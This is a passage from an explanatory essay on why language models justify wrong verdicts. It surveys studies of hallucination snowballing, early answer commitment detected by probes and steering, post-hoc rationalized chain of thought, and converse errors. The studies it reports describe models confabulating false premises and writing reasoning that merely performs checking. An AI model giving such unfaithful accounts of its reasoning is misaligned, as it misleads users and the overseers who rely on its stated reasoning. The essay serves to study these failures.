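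These cases support the third premise, because the same model made a claim after a wrong verdict and rejected it when no verdict came first. But the two prompts differ in more than the presence of a verdict, since "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" also directs the model to one short calculation. A cleaner test would keep the question the same and change only the first word of the reply.

Another problem with the prime questions is that a model that habitually answers "No" to questions about numbers would appear to snowball, because "No" is the wrong answer to "Is 9677 a prime number?" and the right answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" The senator and flight questions don't have this problem, because the wrong verdict was "Yes" and the right answer to the follow-up was "No".

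### How much can a model work out in one token?

These models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many calculations at once, but it needs the results of the previous layer first. A longer question adds calculations to each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this into a theorem about circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are 1 reaches a fixed number. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it, which measures how many steps must happen in sequence. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays the same however long the input gets and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's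 length.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer giving a single immediate answer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to much higher precision. The theorem doesn't cover a model that can read its own earlier output, which is why writing out the steps can help.

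To apply this to the experiment, Zhang and colleagues need the questions to lie outside TC⁰. For the flight questions, they rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little memory. Finding out whether two points in a network are connected is as hard as any problem in L, so if connectivity were in TC⁰, all of L would be too, which complexity theorists don't expect. The case for primes is weaker. They note that if primality testing were in TC⁰ it would also be in L, but they cite no proof that it isn't in L. They give no complexity argument for the senator questions, which mostly require searching through remembered facts.

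Even if the conjectures are true, the theorem applies only to inputs that are "large enough", as both papers acknowledge, and these inputs are small. Testing whether a number below 20,000 is prime requires dividing only by the 34 primes up to 139. No division depends on another, so they can all happen in parallel. The flight questions also need few sequential steps. In the example above, the only flight into I comes from B, the only flight into B comes from G, and nothing flies into G. Two steps backward from I are enough to show that nobody can get there from F. All 500 flight questions use the same network with different letters.

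Some newer work estimates how many sequential steps fit into one token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that Google's Gemma 3 models could carry out between one written token and the next. For the largest model the upper bound is

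11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, and at the maximum length the total is 11,662. The depth is therefore almost fixed, as the theorem assumes, but it is also thousands of operations long. These are upper limits on what the design allows, and training may not teach a model to use them well.

So the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed on 9677. The second premise is still plausible in a weaker form, that the models of 2023 hadn't learned to answer these questions without writing out their working.

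### Asking for the steps first

The best evidence for the weaker version comes from a second condition, in which Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60.13% to 9.40%, and GPT-4's from 83.40% to 3.87%. Neither model got any senator questions wrong. The models evidently had the necessary information but failed to use it when they answered immediately.

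| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong, direct question | ChatGPT: wrong, step by step | GPT-4: wrong, direct question | GPT-4: wrong, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 67.8% | 0.4% | 74.8% | 7.4% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 0% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 27.8% | 88.4% | 4.2% |

When GPT-4 did make a mistake, it still rejected its false claim afterwards in 55 of 58 cases. The paper stresses this high proportion, but the number of snowballed answers had fallen from 1,086 to 55.

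Some of the remaining mistakes began in the middle of the reasoning. In one flight question, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were only two, and then used the nonexistent flight in its route. A wrong intermediate step can therefore lead to further errors, just as a wrong verdict can.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) expanded the study under the same title, adding Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat. That model gave the wrong verdict on 66.67% of the questions and later rejected 93.67% of its false claims. Asking it to think step by step gave mixed results. The researchers also wrote harder questions that each combined three of the originals, such as "Are any of the following numbers not prime: 2171, 2843, 1289?" (All three numbers were supposed to be prime, but 2171 is 13 × 167.) GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered these wrong more than half the time, even when told to think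 step by step. The researchers read the replies and found that the models had again committed to an answer early.

Changing how the program picks tokens made little difference overall. Picking them more randomly left the error rates about the same. The researchers also tried beam search on LLaMA-2, which keeps several candidate replies going (here, ten) so that it can drop one that starts badly in favor of a better one. Errors on the primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, but errors on the senators rose from 53% to 73%, and the average didn't change.

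### Is it a guess or a habit?

GPT-4 got 16.6% of the yes-or-no questions right, so it wasn't guessing at random, which would average 50%. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer, so a bias toward the other answer would push accuracy far below 50%.

GPT-4 usually answered "No" about primes and "Yes" about senators and flights, so a preference for one word can't explain all the results. It could still have had a different default for each subject. "Not prime" would be a sensible default, because only about 11% of whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime.

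Other researchers ran into this problem with the same 500 primes. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of them in March 2023 but only 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers that had no factor below 30. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction.

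Those figures come from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), and a later version of the paper adds 500 composite numbers. On the resulting balanced set, the June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite and was right 51.1% of the time. When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, the March and June versions of both models scored between 50.5% and 60.4%, only slightly better than chance.

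The snowballing error rates in the first table depend heavily on which answer the model tends to give, so they don't measure how often it gets yes-or-no questions wrong in general. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test in March 2024, GPT-4's error rate on the prime questions rose from 74.8% to 98.8%, while its error rate on the senator questions fell from 87.0% to 52.6%. Changes in which answer GPT-4 tends to give could produce both results without any change in its ability.

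Still, a default answer is compatible with the early-commitment argument. A model that has to answer before it can work out the answer may well fall back on its usual one. Bias also explains the rejected claims less easily than it explains the error rates, at least for senators and flights.

### Why do some reasons refute the verdict?

A model can give the wrong verdict and then reach the right answer in its explanation. Chen and colleagues give an example from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When asked whether 17077 is prime, the model began with "[No]", went through a series of possible divisors, found that none of them worked and concluded that 17077 is a prime number. If it had written whatever fit its verdict, its reasons should have been false. Zhang and colleagues go as far as writing that the explanation after a wrong verdict "inevitably will be incorrect", which this example contradicts.

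The difference may lie in what the model writes immediately after the verdict. Zhang and colleagues asked a plain question, and GPT-4 typically replied that the number wasn't prime and could be factored. Because the number was prime, any factors it then gave had to be wrong. Chen and colleagues told the model to think step by step and then answer. GPT-3.5 still answered first, but then began a general method for testing primes. That method can start with a true statement, such as "17077 is not divisible by 2", and doesn't have to conclude that the number is not prime.

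This is only a hypothesis, because the two prompts differ in several ways and neither study varied the wording after the verdict while keeping the model and the number the same. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many replies refuted their own verdicts, so the relative frequency of the two outcomes is also unknown.

It is also unclear how much checking GPT-3.5 did. It wrote that 17077 isn't divisible by 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 or any other odd number up to about 130, but showed no division. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the models usually listed the possible divisors and then skipped to the conclusion without dividing. Perhaps written primality checks tended to end in "prime" whatever the number was. If so, the contradictory reply would reflect two tendencies, one for the opening word and one for the end of the check, and no real calculation. One test would be to make the model open with "[No]"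 for a composite such as 9,763 (13 × 751) and see whether its check still ended in "prime".

A model can also withdraw its verdict, as Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in a small number of cases. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' own reasoning and let the models continue. Success rates fell by an average of 61.6 percentage points, excluding DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which had a much smaller drop. The fall was 78.1 points for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 41.7 points for larger ones. Larger models recover more often, but these errors were in the reasoning, not in an opening verdict. It is still unknown what determines whether a model defends, refutes or withdraws a wrong verdict.

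### Could training explain the guessing instead?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how models are tested rather than on how much fits into one token. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right therefore averages p points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess. This could help explain why the replies opened with a verdict instead of "I would have to work that out".

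They also object to blaming errors on models writing one word at a time, since people speak that way too. Their mathematical result applies to any model fitted to a body of text, whatever order it writes in. The result is roughly that a model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid.

But they make the point about word order while "ignoring computation", and the second premise is about limited computation. One of their main examples is a person's birthday, which a model may have no information about. GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 isn't a factor of 9677 when asked, so missing information doesn't explain why it wrote 13 × 745. Rewarded guessing may account for the wrong verdict, but explaining the false factorization still requires something like the third premise.

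Diffusion models, which can fill in the end of a text before settling the beginning, provide some evidence that writing order matters. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the researchers told such a model to give its answer first and then its reasons. After four passes its leading answer was 9, which was wrong, but it finished the reasoning over the next three passes and changed the answer to 8. In other cases, though, the model locked in an early answer before its reasoning had settled.

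### Newer models answering without reasoning

There appears to be no published rerun of the three question sets on models of 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence concerns arithmetic. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer immediately with a number and no working. The problems had five to seven operations, for example

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

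where // means division rounded down. The answer is 2,034. The first subtraction can happen at any time, but the other five operations have to happen in order, starting with −35 × 23.

| Model | Correct, problem given once | Correct, problem given ten times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |

Newer models can clearly do more without writing out their reasoning. Repeating the problem helped the three newer models. The repetition adds no information or layers, but it gives the model more tokens across which to work in parallel. Counting from 1 to 100 before the answer also helped Claude Opus 4.5 but cut Gemini 3 Pro's score to 31.8%.

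Immediate answers are still much less accurate than reasoned ones. On a separate set of fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right when it answered immediately and 90.6% when it could reason first. These results bear only on the second premise, since Greenblatt didn't ask the models to justify their answers.

Reasoning models normally work through a question before giving a verdict, but they may still commit to one early in their reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the first reasoning step was wrong. The drop was 43% on difficult questions and 33% on easier ones, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the drop.

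Models can also give false reasons when they have no verdict to defend. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested whether reasoning models could tell if the points of a network can be coloured so that no two linked points have the same colour. Every model sometimes invented links, much as GPT-4 had invented flights. The models whose reasoning the researchers could read often did this even in replies that didn't wrongly call the network uncolourable. In a considerable number of those replies, the model noticed the mistake and corrected it before answering.

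## Reasoning backward from a settled verdict

In the snowballing experiment, a wrong verdict was already in the text when the model began to justify it. For many questions, a model that writes its reasons first can still reach an answer before writing anything, because it has already processed the whole question. Its reasons may then be post-hoc rationalization, written only to support that answer.

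Rationalization is a problem because many explanations fit the same outcome. *Recon* (2026), a paper on modelling users' choices, gives the example of someone who orders orange juice. "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit the order, so anyone who knows the order can write an explanation that fits without knowing the real reason.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a question that seems to invite backward reasoning. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 210 times under various instructions, recommending walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Letting it write a long chain of thought first barely helped. One typical reply discussed walking speed, weather and effort and mentioned that the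 car might already be near the car wash, but did not work out where the car was.

The reply reads like a case for walking, but its bad reasoning and wrong answer don't prove that the answer came first. A model that missed the point of the question would write much the same reply. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the model, which Jo did for 22 replies, using a second model that answers questions about the first one's internal state. For the point just before the recommendation, the second model answered "walk" in 15 of the 22 replies, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It also answered "walk" in five of the six replies that ended in "drive", so the reasoning may sometimes have overturned a first answer. But the sample is small, and the second model worked only when Jo's question named both options.

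### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues ran a larger test on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models can write a chain of thought but aren't reasoning models. They had to choose between two options in four tasks:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
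- Logical deduction: does a statement about three objects fit a description of their order?
- Social judgment: is an action, such as telling on people, appropriate?
- Sports: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's internal state at the colon, before it had written any reasoning. At every token, each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers took 500 training questions for each task and averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes". They did the same for "no" and subtracted one average from the other:

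w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction pointing from "no" towards "yes". A simple detector of this kind is called a probe. To score a new question with activation x, the researchers computed the cosine of the angle between x and w:

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Then w is (2, −1). A new activation of (3, 0) scores 0.89 and one of (1, 3) scores −0.14, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to be a "yes".

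The table shows the probes' AUC on 500 new questions per task. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random question the model later answers "yes" higher than a random one it later answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
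| Social judgment | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

These figures are for the best layer in each model. The researchers seem to have picked that layer using the same 500 questions, which would inflate the scores slightly. Even so, the final answer was highly predictable in three of the four tasks before the model wrote any reasoning.

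Logical deduction is the exception, and it is also where a chain of thought helped most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on those questions rose from 65.4% without a chain of thought to 89.6% with one. Its accuracy on anachronisms hardly changed, from 87.4% to 87.8%. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models mostly work out their answers to the logic questions while they write.

However, a high score doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with "..." in 50 correct replies for each model and task, then had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, which suggests that the models seldom needed the reasoning. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its sports answers, even though the probe had predicted them well. Conversely, Qwen 2.5 3B changed none of its logic answers, although the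 probe had predicted them poorly. The probe reads only one position in the text, and a model can keep working on the question as it processes later tokens.

It is also unclear whether w stands for "my answer is yes". When the researchers translated the directions into words from the models' vocabulary, many of the top words were gibberish, but "impossible" appeared for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social judgment. The researchers suggest that the probe detects a judgment like "this is impossible", which then determines the answer.

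### Flipping the answer from inside

A probe can predict an answer without having found anything that causes it. To test for a cause, Cox and colleagues changed the activations while the model was writing, a method called steering. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of w:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The experiments used questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, with strengths from 2 to 20.

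Any large enough disturbance might change an answer by confusing the model. As a control, the researchers therefore also added random vectors, each as long as w and at right angles to it. In the two-number example, (1, 2) is such a vector. Adding it to the activation (1, 3) gives (2, 5), which is no further along w than (1, 3) was. Adding w instead gives (3, 2), which is well towards "yes".

Pushing along w flipped more answers than pushing in random directions in every model and task. Random pushes also flipped some answers, and at high strength they flipped about half, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options. Random pushes flipped fewer answers in the larger models, but pushes along w did not, so the gap was widest for those models. This is good evidence that w is related specifically to the answer.

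This is weaker evidence that the model had settled on an answer before reasoning. The researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the flips may come from the push acting directly on the last few words. They acknowledge this and suggest a future test that stops the push before the answer.

### What the models wrote after a flip

The replies after a flip are the part of the study most relevant to self-contradiction, because the researchers knew that something other than the reasoning was influencing the answers. GPT-5-mini sorted the replies into the four kinds described earlier. The table gives the counts for a random sample of 200 replies.

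| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises true | Sound: 5 | Non-entailment: 40 |
| At least one false premise | Confabulation: 47 | Hallucination: 108 |

One confabulation involves three golfers. Mya finished below Ada, Mel finished above Ada, and the question was whether "Ada finished first" is plausible. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had correctly answered "no". With a weak push towards "yes", it wrote, "Mel finished above Ada, which means Ada finished above Mel." That was the only false step it needed to reach the new answer, and it reasoned correctly from there to the conclusion that Ada had beaten both of the others.

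In a case of non-entailment, the description said limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, and the question was whether "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible. Under a strong push towards "no", Gemma 2 2B repeated that limes were the cheapest but answered that the statement was implausible. This is the same failure as "True, 6 is divisible by 2 but not by 4". Forcing an answer on a model can therefore produce a justification that contradicts the answer, as well as one made up to support it.

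Cox and colleagues use both kinds of reply to argue that w encodes the answer. Choosing a suitable false premise takes some reasoning ability, so confabulation counts against the idea that steering only disrupts the model. They also argue that non-entailment shows the answer changing independently of the written reasons. This second argument is weaker, because steering that affected only the final words would also produce correct reasons followed by a wrong answer.

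The counts are a poor guide to how often any of this happens in ordinary use. The researchers forced the wrong answers, and their sample includes replies produced under very strong steering, where the text was often incoherent. One reply in the hallucination group contains the non-word "choyevness". Hallucination generally became more common with stronger steering.

The judge is another source of error. It labeled five replies sound, although all 200 answers were wrong and so none of the reasoning could have been sound. On a second run over the same replies, it gave 163 of them the same label. Some of its labels are also debatable. For example, it labeled one reply confabulation for equating "telling on people" with whistleblowing, which is arguably a generous reading rather than a false fact.

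### Do reasoning models settle on an answer early?

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, and got much weaker results. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task, steering flipped barely more answers than the random control. They suggest that reasoning models do most of their reasoning in the chain of thought and rely less on an initial guess.

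The failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B may instead reflect the steering method more than how reasoning models work in general. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left it out of their own steering experiments because this design calls for a different technique.

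Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of software tools and had to decide whether to call one. Just before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions. Steering with a control direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

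In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers pushed it towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume at 100, and set it. On one of the two tests, this push flipped 62 of Qwen3-4B's decisions, and two judge models agreed that 53 of those replies had invented facts or intentions to support the new decision. Pushing against using a tool mostly led to long hesitation instead. The judges knew which replies the researchers had steered, and this may have influenced their judgments. As in the study by Cox and colleagues, the push continued throughout the reply.

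Choosing a tool often just means checking whether a suitable one is on the list, so models may make these decisions unusually early. Studies of a wider range of questions have had mixed results. Researchers usually cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence and found that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases. After its last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that when a model eventually got a problem right, it could give the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time.

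The difficulty of the questions probably explains part of the difference. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared how well a probe could predict the final answer with how well another model could predict it from reading the reasoning so far. On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe's predictions were far better from the start. On graduate-level science questions, they started out much worse and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and the other model's rates of improvement differed by 0.417 on the easier test and only 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS 120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so some of the gap remained on the harder questions.

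*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's answer typically settled in a single step partway through its reasoning. Gemma 4 reached that step after 13–23% of its reasoning and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. The reasoning after that step often looked like careful rechecking but had little influence on the answer. Before it, the models sometimes held one answer confidently and then switched to another. The researchers removed every case in which the model was right without reasoning, so their results describe only questions that needed some. They probably excluded statements as simple as "Every number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4", on which a model is likely to reach its verdict early.

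### Does a strong first answer bend the reasoning?

An early answer does no harm if the model drops it when the reasons point elsewhere. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how readily models do that. They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and took a model's "belief" to be the probability it gave each option when it answered without reasoning. They measured how spread out the belief was by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

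H = −(1 / log n) · Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

Here n is the number of options and Pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is 1 if a model gives two options 50% each, 0.47 if it gives them 90% and 10%, and 0 if it is certain.

On common-sense questions, Mistral 7B's reasoning was shorter when its initial belief was stronger. More of the text explained the answer and less of it ruled out the alternatives, and the final answer more often matched the initial one. Reasoning slightly lowered the model's accuracy on these questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems.

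These correlations don't prove bias, because models are often confident when a question is easy, and an easy question needs only a short explanation that ends at the obvious answer. Wan and colleagues found stronger evidence by giving one model reasoning that another had written, choosing cases where it supported a different answer from the first model's initial choice. OLMo2-7B followed Mistral's reasoning 77.6% of the time when its own belief was weak but only 50% when that belief was strong. With the roles reversed, the figures were 83.3% and 51%. The experiment measured whether a model followed the reasoning, not whether it should have, so models that kept their initial answers may sometimes have been correct.

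### Reasoning written with the answer supplied

In those experiments, researchers had to infer the model's first answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a case where the answer is known because the model receives it along with the question. Developers do this when they have good answers but no reasoning to train a new model on. They ask a model to write the reasoning that leads from the question to the answer. In the earlier notation, this model samples its reasoning from p(R | Q, A), as it does when it justifies an answer-first verdict, while the new model will have to sample from p(R | Q).

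Peng and colleagues measured the influence of the supplied answer in three ways. Word overlap is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning, leaving out words that were already in the question. Recoverability is how much the finished reasoning helps to predict the answer. The third measure, which they call trajectory anchoring, is how much less uncertain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer:

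average over t of [ H(rₜ | Q, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₁…rₜ₋₁) ]

Here rₜ is the t-th token of the reasoning and H is the entropy of the model's prediction for it. If seeing the answer made no difference, the result would be 0. The table shows all three measures on a common scale, where lower values mean less influence.

| Instruction to the model | Word overlap | Trajectory anchoring | Recoverability |
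|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made the reasoning look slightly more independent, but the answer had more influence on each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, which requires keeping the bear in mind. This is a guess about the mechanism, and they didn't look inside the model to check it. Even if they are wrong, a conclusion that appears only in the last line may still have strongly influenced the reasoning before it.

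When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on this reasoning, its score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. They believe the model had picked up a confident, direct style that only works when the answer is already known. But the training questions contained little competition-level mathematics, which could account for much of the drop, and even the best version of their outline method reached only 44.2%. None of the AIME results come from a model trained on reasoning written without the answer. On a test of general chat questions, training on such reasoning gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for reasoning written with the answer supplied. This difference is small, so seeing the answer may lower performance less on its own than the AIME figures suggest.

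### Guessing and then checking

Mathematicians often start from a verdict too. Someone who works out n² − n for the first few whole numbers gets 0, 2, 6, 12 and 20, and may guess that the result is always even. The search for a proof then starts from the conclusion, but it isn't rationalization. It ends with n² − n = n(n − 1), a product of two neighbouring whole numbers, one of which must be even.

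The first results of n² − n + 11, the formula from earlier, are all prime. A mathematician might guess that it always gives a prime and try to prove this with the same approach, writing the formula as n(n − 1) + 11. But when n is 11, both parts are multiples of 11, so the result can't be prime. The attempted proof has refuted the guess, so the mathematician gives it up. A rationalizer would keep the guess and adjust the reasons, as Qwen 2.5 1.5B did with the golfers.

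So what makes guessing first legitimate is that the check can fail, and that the verdict changes if it does. A reader who sees only the finished argument can't observe this directly, but can ask how easily the writer could have produced an equally convincing argument for a false claim. In terms of probability, the argument's value as evidence depends on the ratio

p(convincing argument | claim is true) / p(convincing argument | claim is false)

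How strongly a justification supports a claim depends on how much more likely the justification is to be written if the claim is true than if it is false. A reader who has checked every step of a proof can be almost certain of its conclusion, because a false claim has no valid proof. This holds even if the writer started from the conclusion. On whether telling on people is appropriate, a fluent writer could defend either side about equally well, so a paragraph defending one side tells the reader very little about which is right.

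A good checker must be willing to change its verdict for good reasons, but it must also resist bad arguments. Cox and colleagues also replaced models' correct reasoning with a version that contained a subtle mistake. On anachronisms, where the probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, the models switched to the wrong answer in 52% to 78% of cases.

Most true-or-false questions outside mathematics don't allow a proof, so the reader depends on the writer having looked fairly at the evidence on both sides. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised a test for this that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If you can predict that thinking about a question will make you more confident, you should already be more confident now. For a rational thinker with current belief b, the expected change is therefore zero:

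E[Δb | b] = 0

The researchers had a model rate the belief that another model expressed at each step of its reasoning. They fitted a line, Δb = M·b + c, relating the change in belief, Δb, to the starting belief, b. A positive slope M means that higher starting beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones, so the reasoning entrenches the starting view. M was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought set-ups, which covered forecasts, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. Telling the models to think critically barely reduced M.

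The slopes were mostly small. The average for forecasts was 0.037, so starting at 80% instead of 30% predicts an extra change of about two percentage points per step. Some of this may also come from sound reasoning, since a model that opens cautiously and states its view more firmly after working through the question would get a positive slope. However, He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate in set-ups with steeper slopes, which initial caution alone wouldn't obviously cause. They could not show the same link for decisions on papers.

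## Justifications that prove the converse, give one example or repeat the statement

A justification can point the same way as its verdict and still fail to establish it. Each of these defences of the false statement "Every number divisible by 2 is divisible by 4" sounds like support:

- "True, because every multiple of 4 is even" proves the converse.
- "True, because 8 is divisible by 2 and by 4" gives one example.
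- "True, because even numbers are multiples of 4" repeats the statement.

Covering the verdict exposes a contradiction quickly, but it works less well here, since someone who reads only the reasons may still guess "true".

### Proving the converse

The statement has the form "if P then Q", where P is "divisible by 2" and Q is "divisible by 4". A converse error is inferring "if P then Q" from "if Q then P".

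Proving "if Q then P" doesn't settle whether "if P then Q" is true. The first statement means that no whole number has Q without P, and the second means that none has P without Q. If P is "divisible by 2" and Q is "divisible by 4", the first statement is true but the second is false, because 6 has P without Q. If Q is "ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" instead, both statements are true.

The error can also occur with a single case, as in the argument that 6 is a multiple of 4 because every multiple of 4 is even and 6 is even. Logicians call this affirming the consequent.

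*Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. III* (2026), an article in the Canadian Mathematical Society's CMS Notes, includes a real answer about lattices that seems to contain a converse error. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two elements x and y have a join, x ∨ y, the smallest element at or above both, and a meet, x ∧ y, the largest element at or below both. The positive whole numbers form a lattice when ordered by divisibility. The join of 4 and 6 is 12, their least common multiple, and their meet is 2, their greatest common divisor. A lattice is distributive if x ∧ (y ∨ z) always equals (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z). Modular lattices obey a weaker rule, so every distributive lattice is modular, but some modular lattices are not distributive.

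ChatGPT was asked whether, in a finite modular lattice, an element a that is not the join of smaller elements must satisfy a ≤ b or a ≤ c whenever a ≤ b ∨ c. It answered "Yes" and explained that "modularity allows the inequality to be distributed over the join". Modularity doesn't allow this, although distributivity would. For a counterexample, take the lattice consisting of a plane, a point in it, and three lines a, b and c through that point. The join of b and c is the plane, which contains a, but a lies in neither b nor c.

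Distributivity implies modularity, but ChatGPT's argument relies on the converse, that modularity implies distributivity. The article doesn't call this a converse error, and the reply never mentions the true rule, so ChatGPT may instead have used the wrong definition of modularity.

Sun and Saparov (2025) give a clearer case in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* They told models some facts about invented creatures and asked for general rules that would explain a set of observations. In one problem, Amy, Jerry and Pamela were all "dalpists", and the observations were that all three were also "rompuses". The rule "Dalpists are rompuses" explains this, but the model wrote the converse, "Rompuses are dalpists". That rule fits the facts, because every known rompus is a dalpist, but it doesn't explain why Pamela, a dalpist, is a rompus.

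Sun and Saparov call this "wrong ontology direction", where an ontology is a system of kinds and sub-kinds. They identified the error by reading 200 responses, then had GPT-4o sort the rest. Models made this error less often than they added rules that the explanation didn't need.

*Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses "wrong direction" in a different sense, for mistaking an effect for its cause. An example is "Why do meteors always land in craters?", as if craters attracted meteors. The question comes from SmartyPat-Bench, the paper's collection of 502 Reddit posts with faulty logic, many of them joke questions. The paper calls the converse error "improper transposition". Its example is that rain makes the ground wet, so wet ground must mean rain, which overlooks sprinklers.

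Xu and colleagues tested whether nine models could name the fallacy in a given sentence. On 20 computer-generated converse errors, scores ranged from 0% for Llama 3.1 to 95% for o3-mini and Claude 3.7. Seven of the nine models recognized none of the converse errors in the Reddit posts, but judging by the scores, there were only about three such posts. All the models tended to find fallacies in sound sentences.

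One study asked models to propose rules, and the other asked them to label mistakes in sentences they were given. They show that a model can reverse an implication or miss a reversal. Neither gave models a true-or-false exam, so they don't show how often models justify an answer by proving the converse.

### When arguing backward is reasonable

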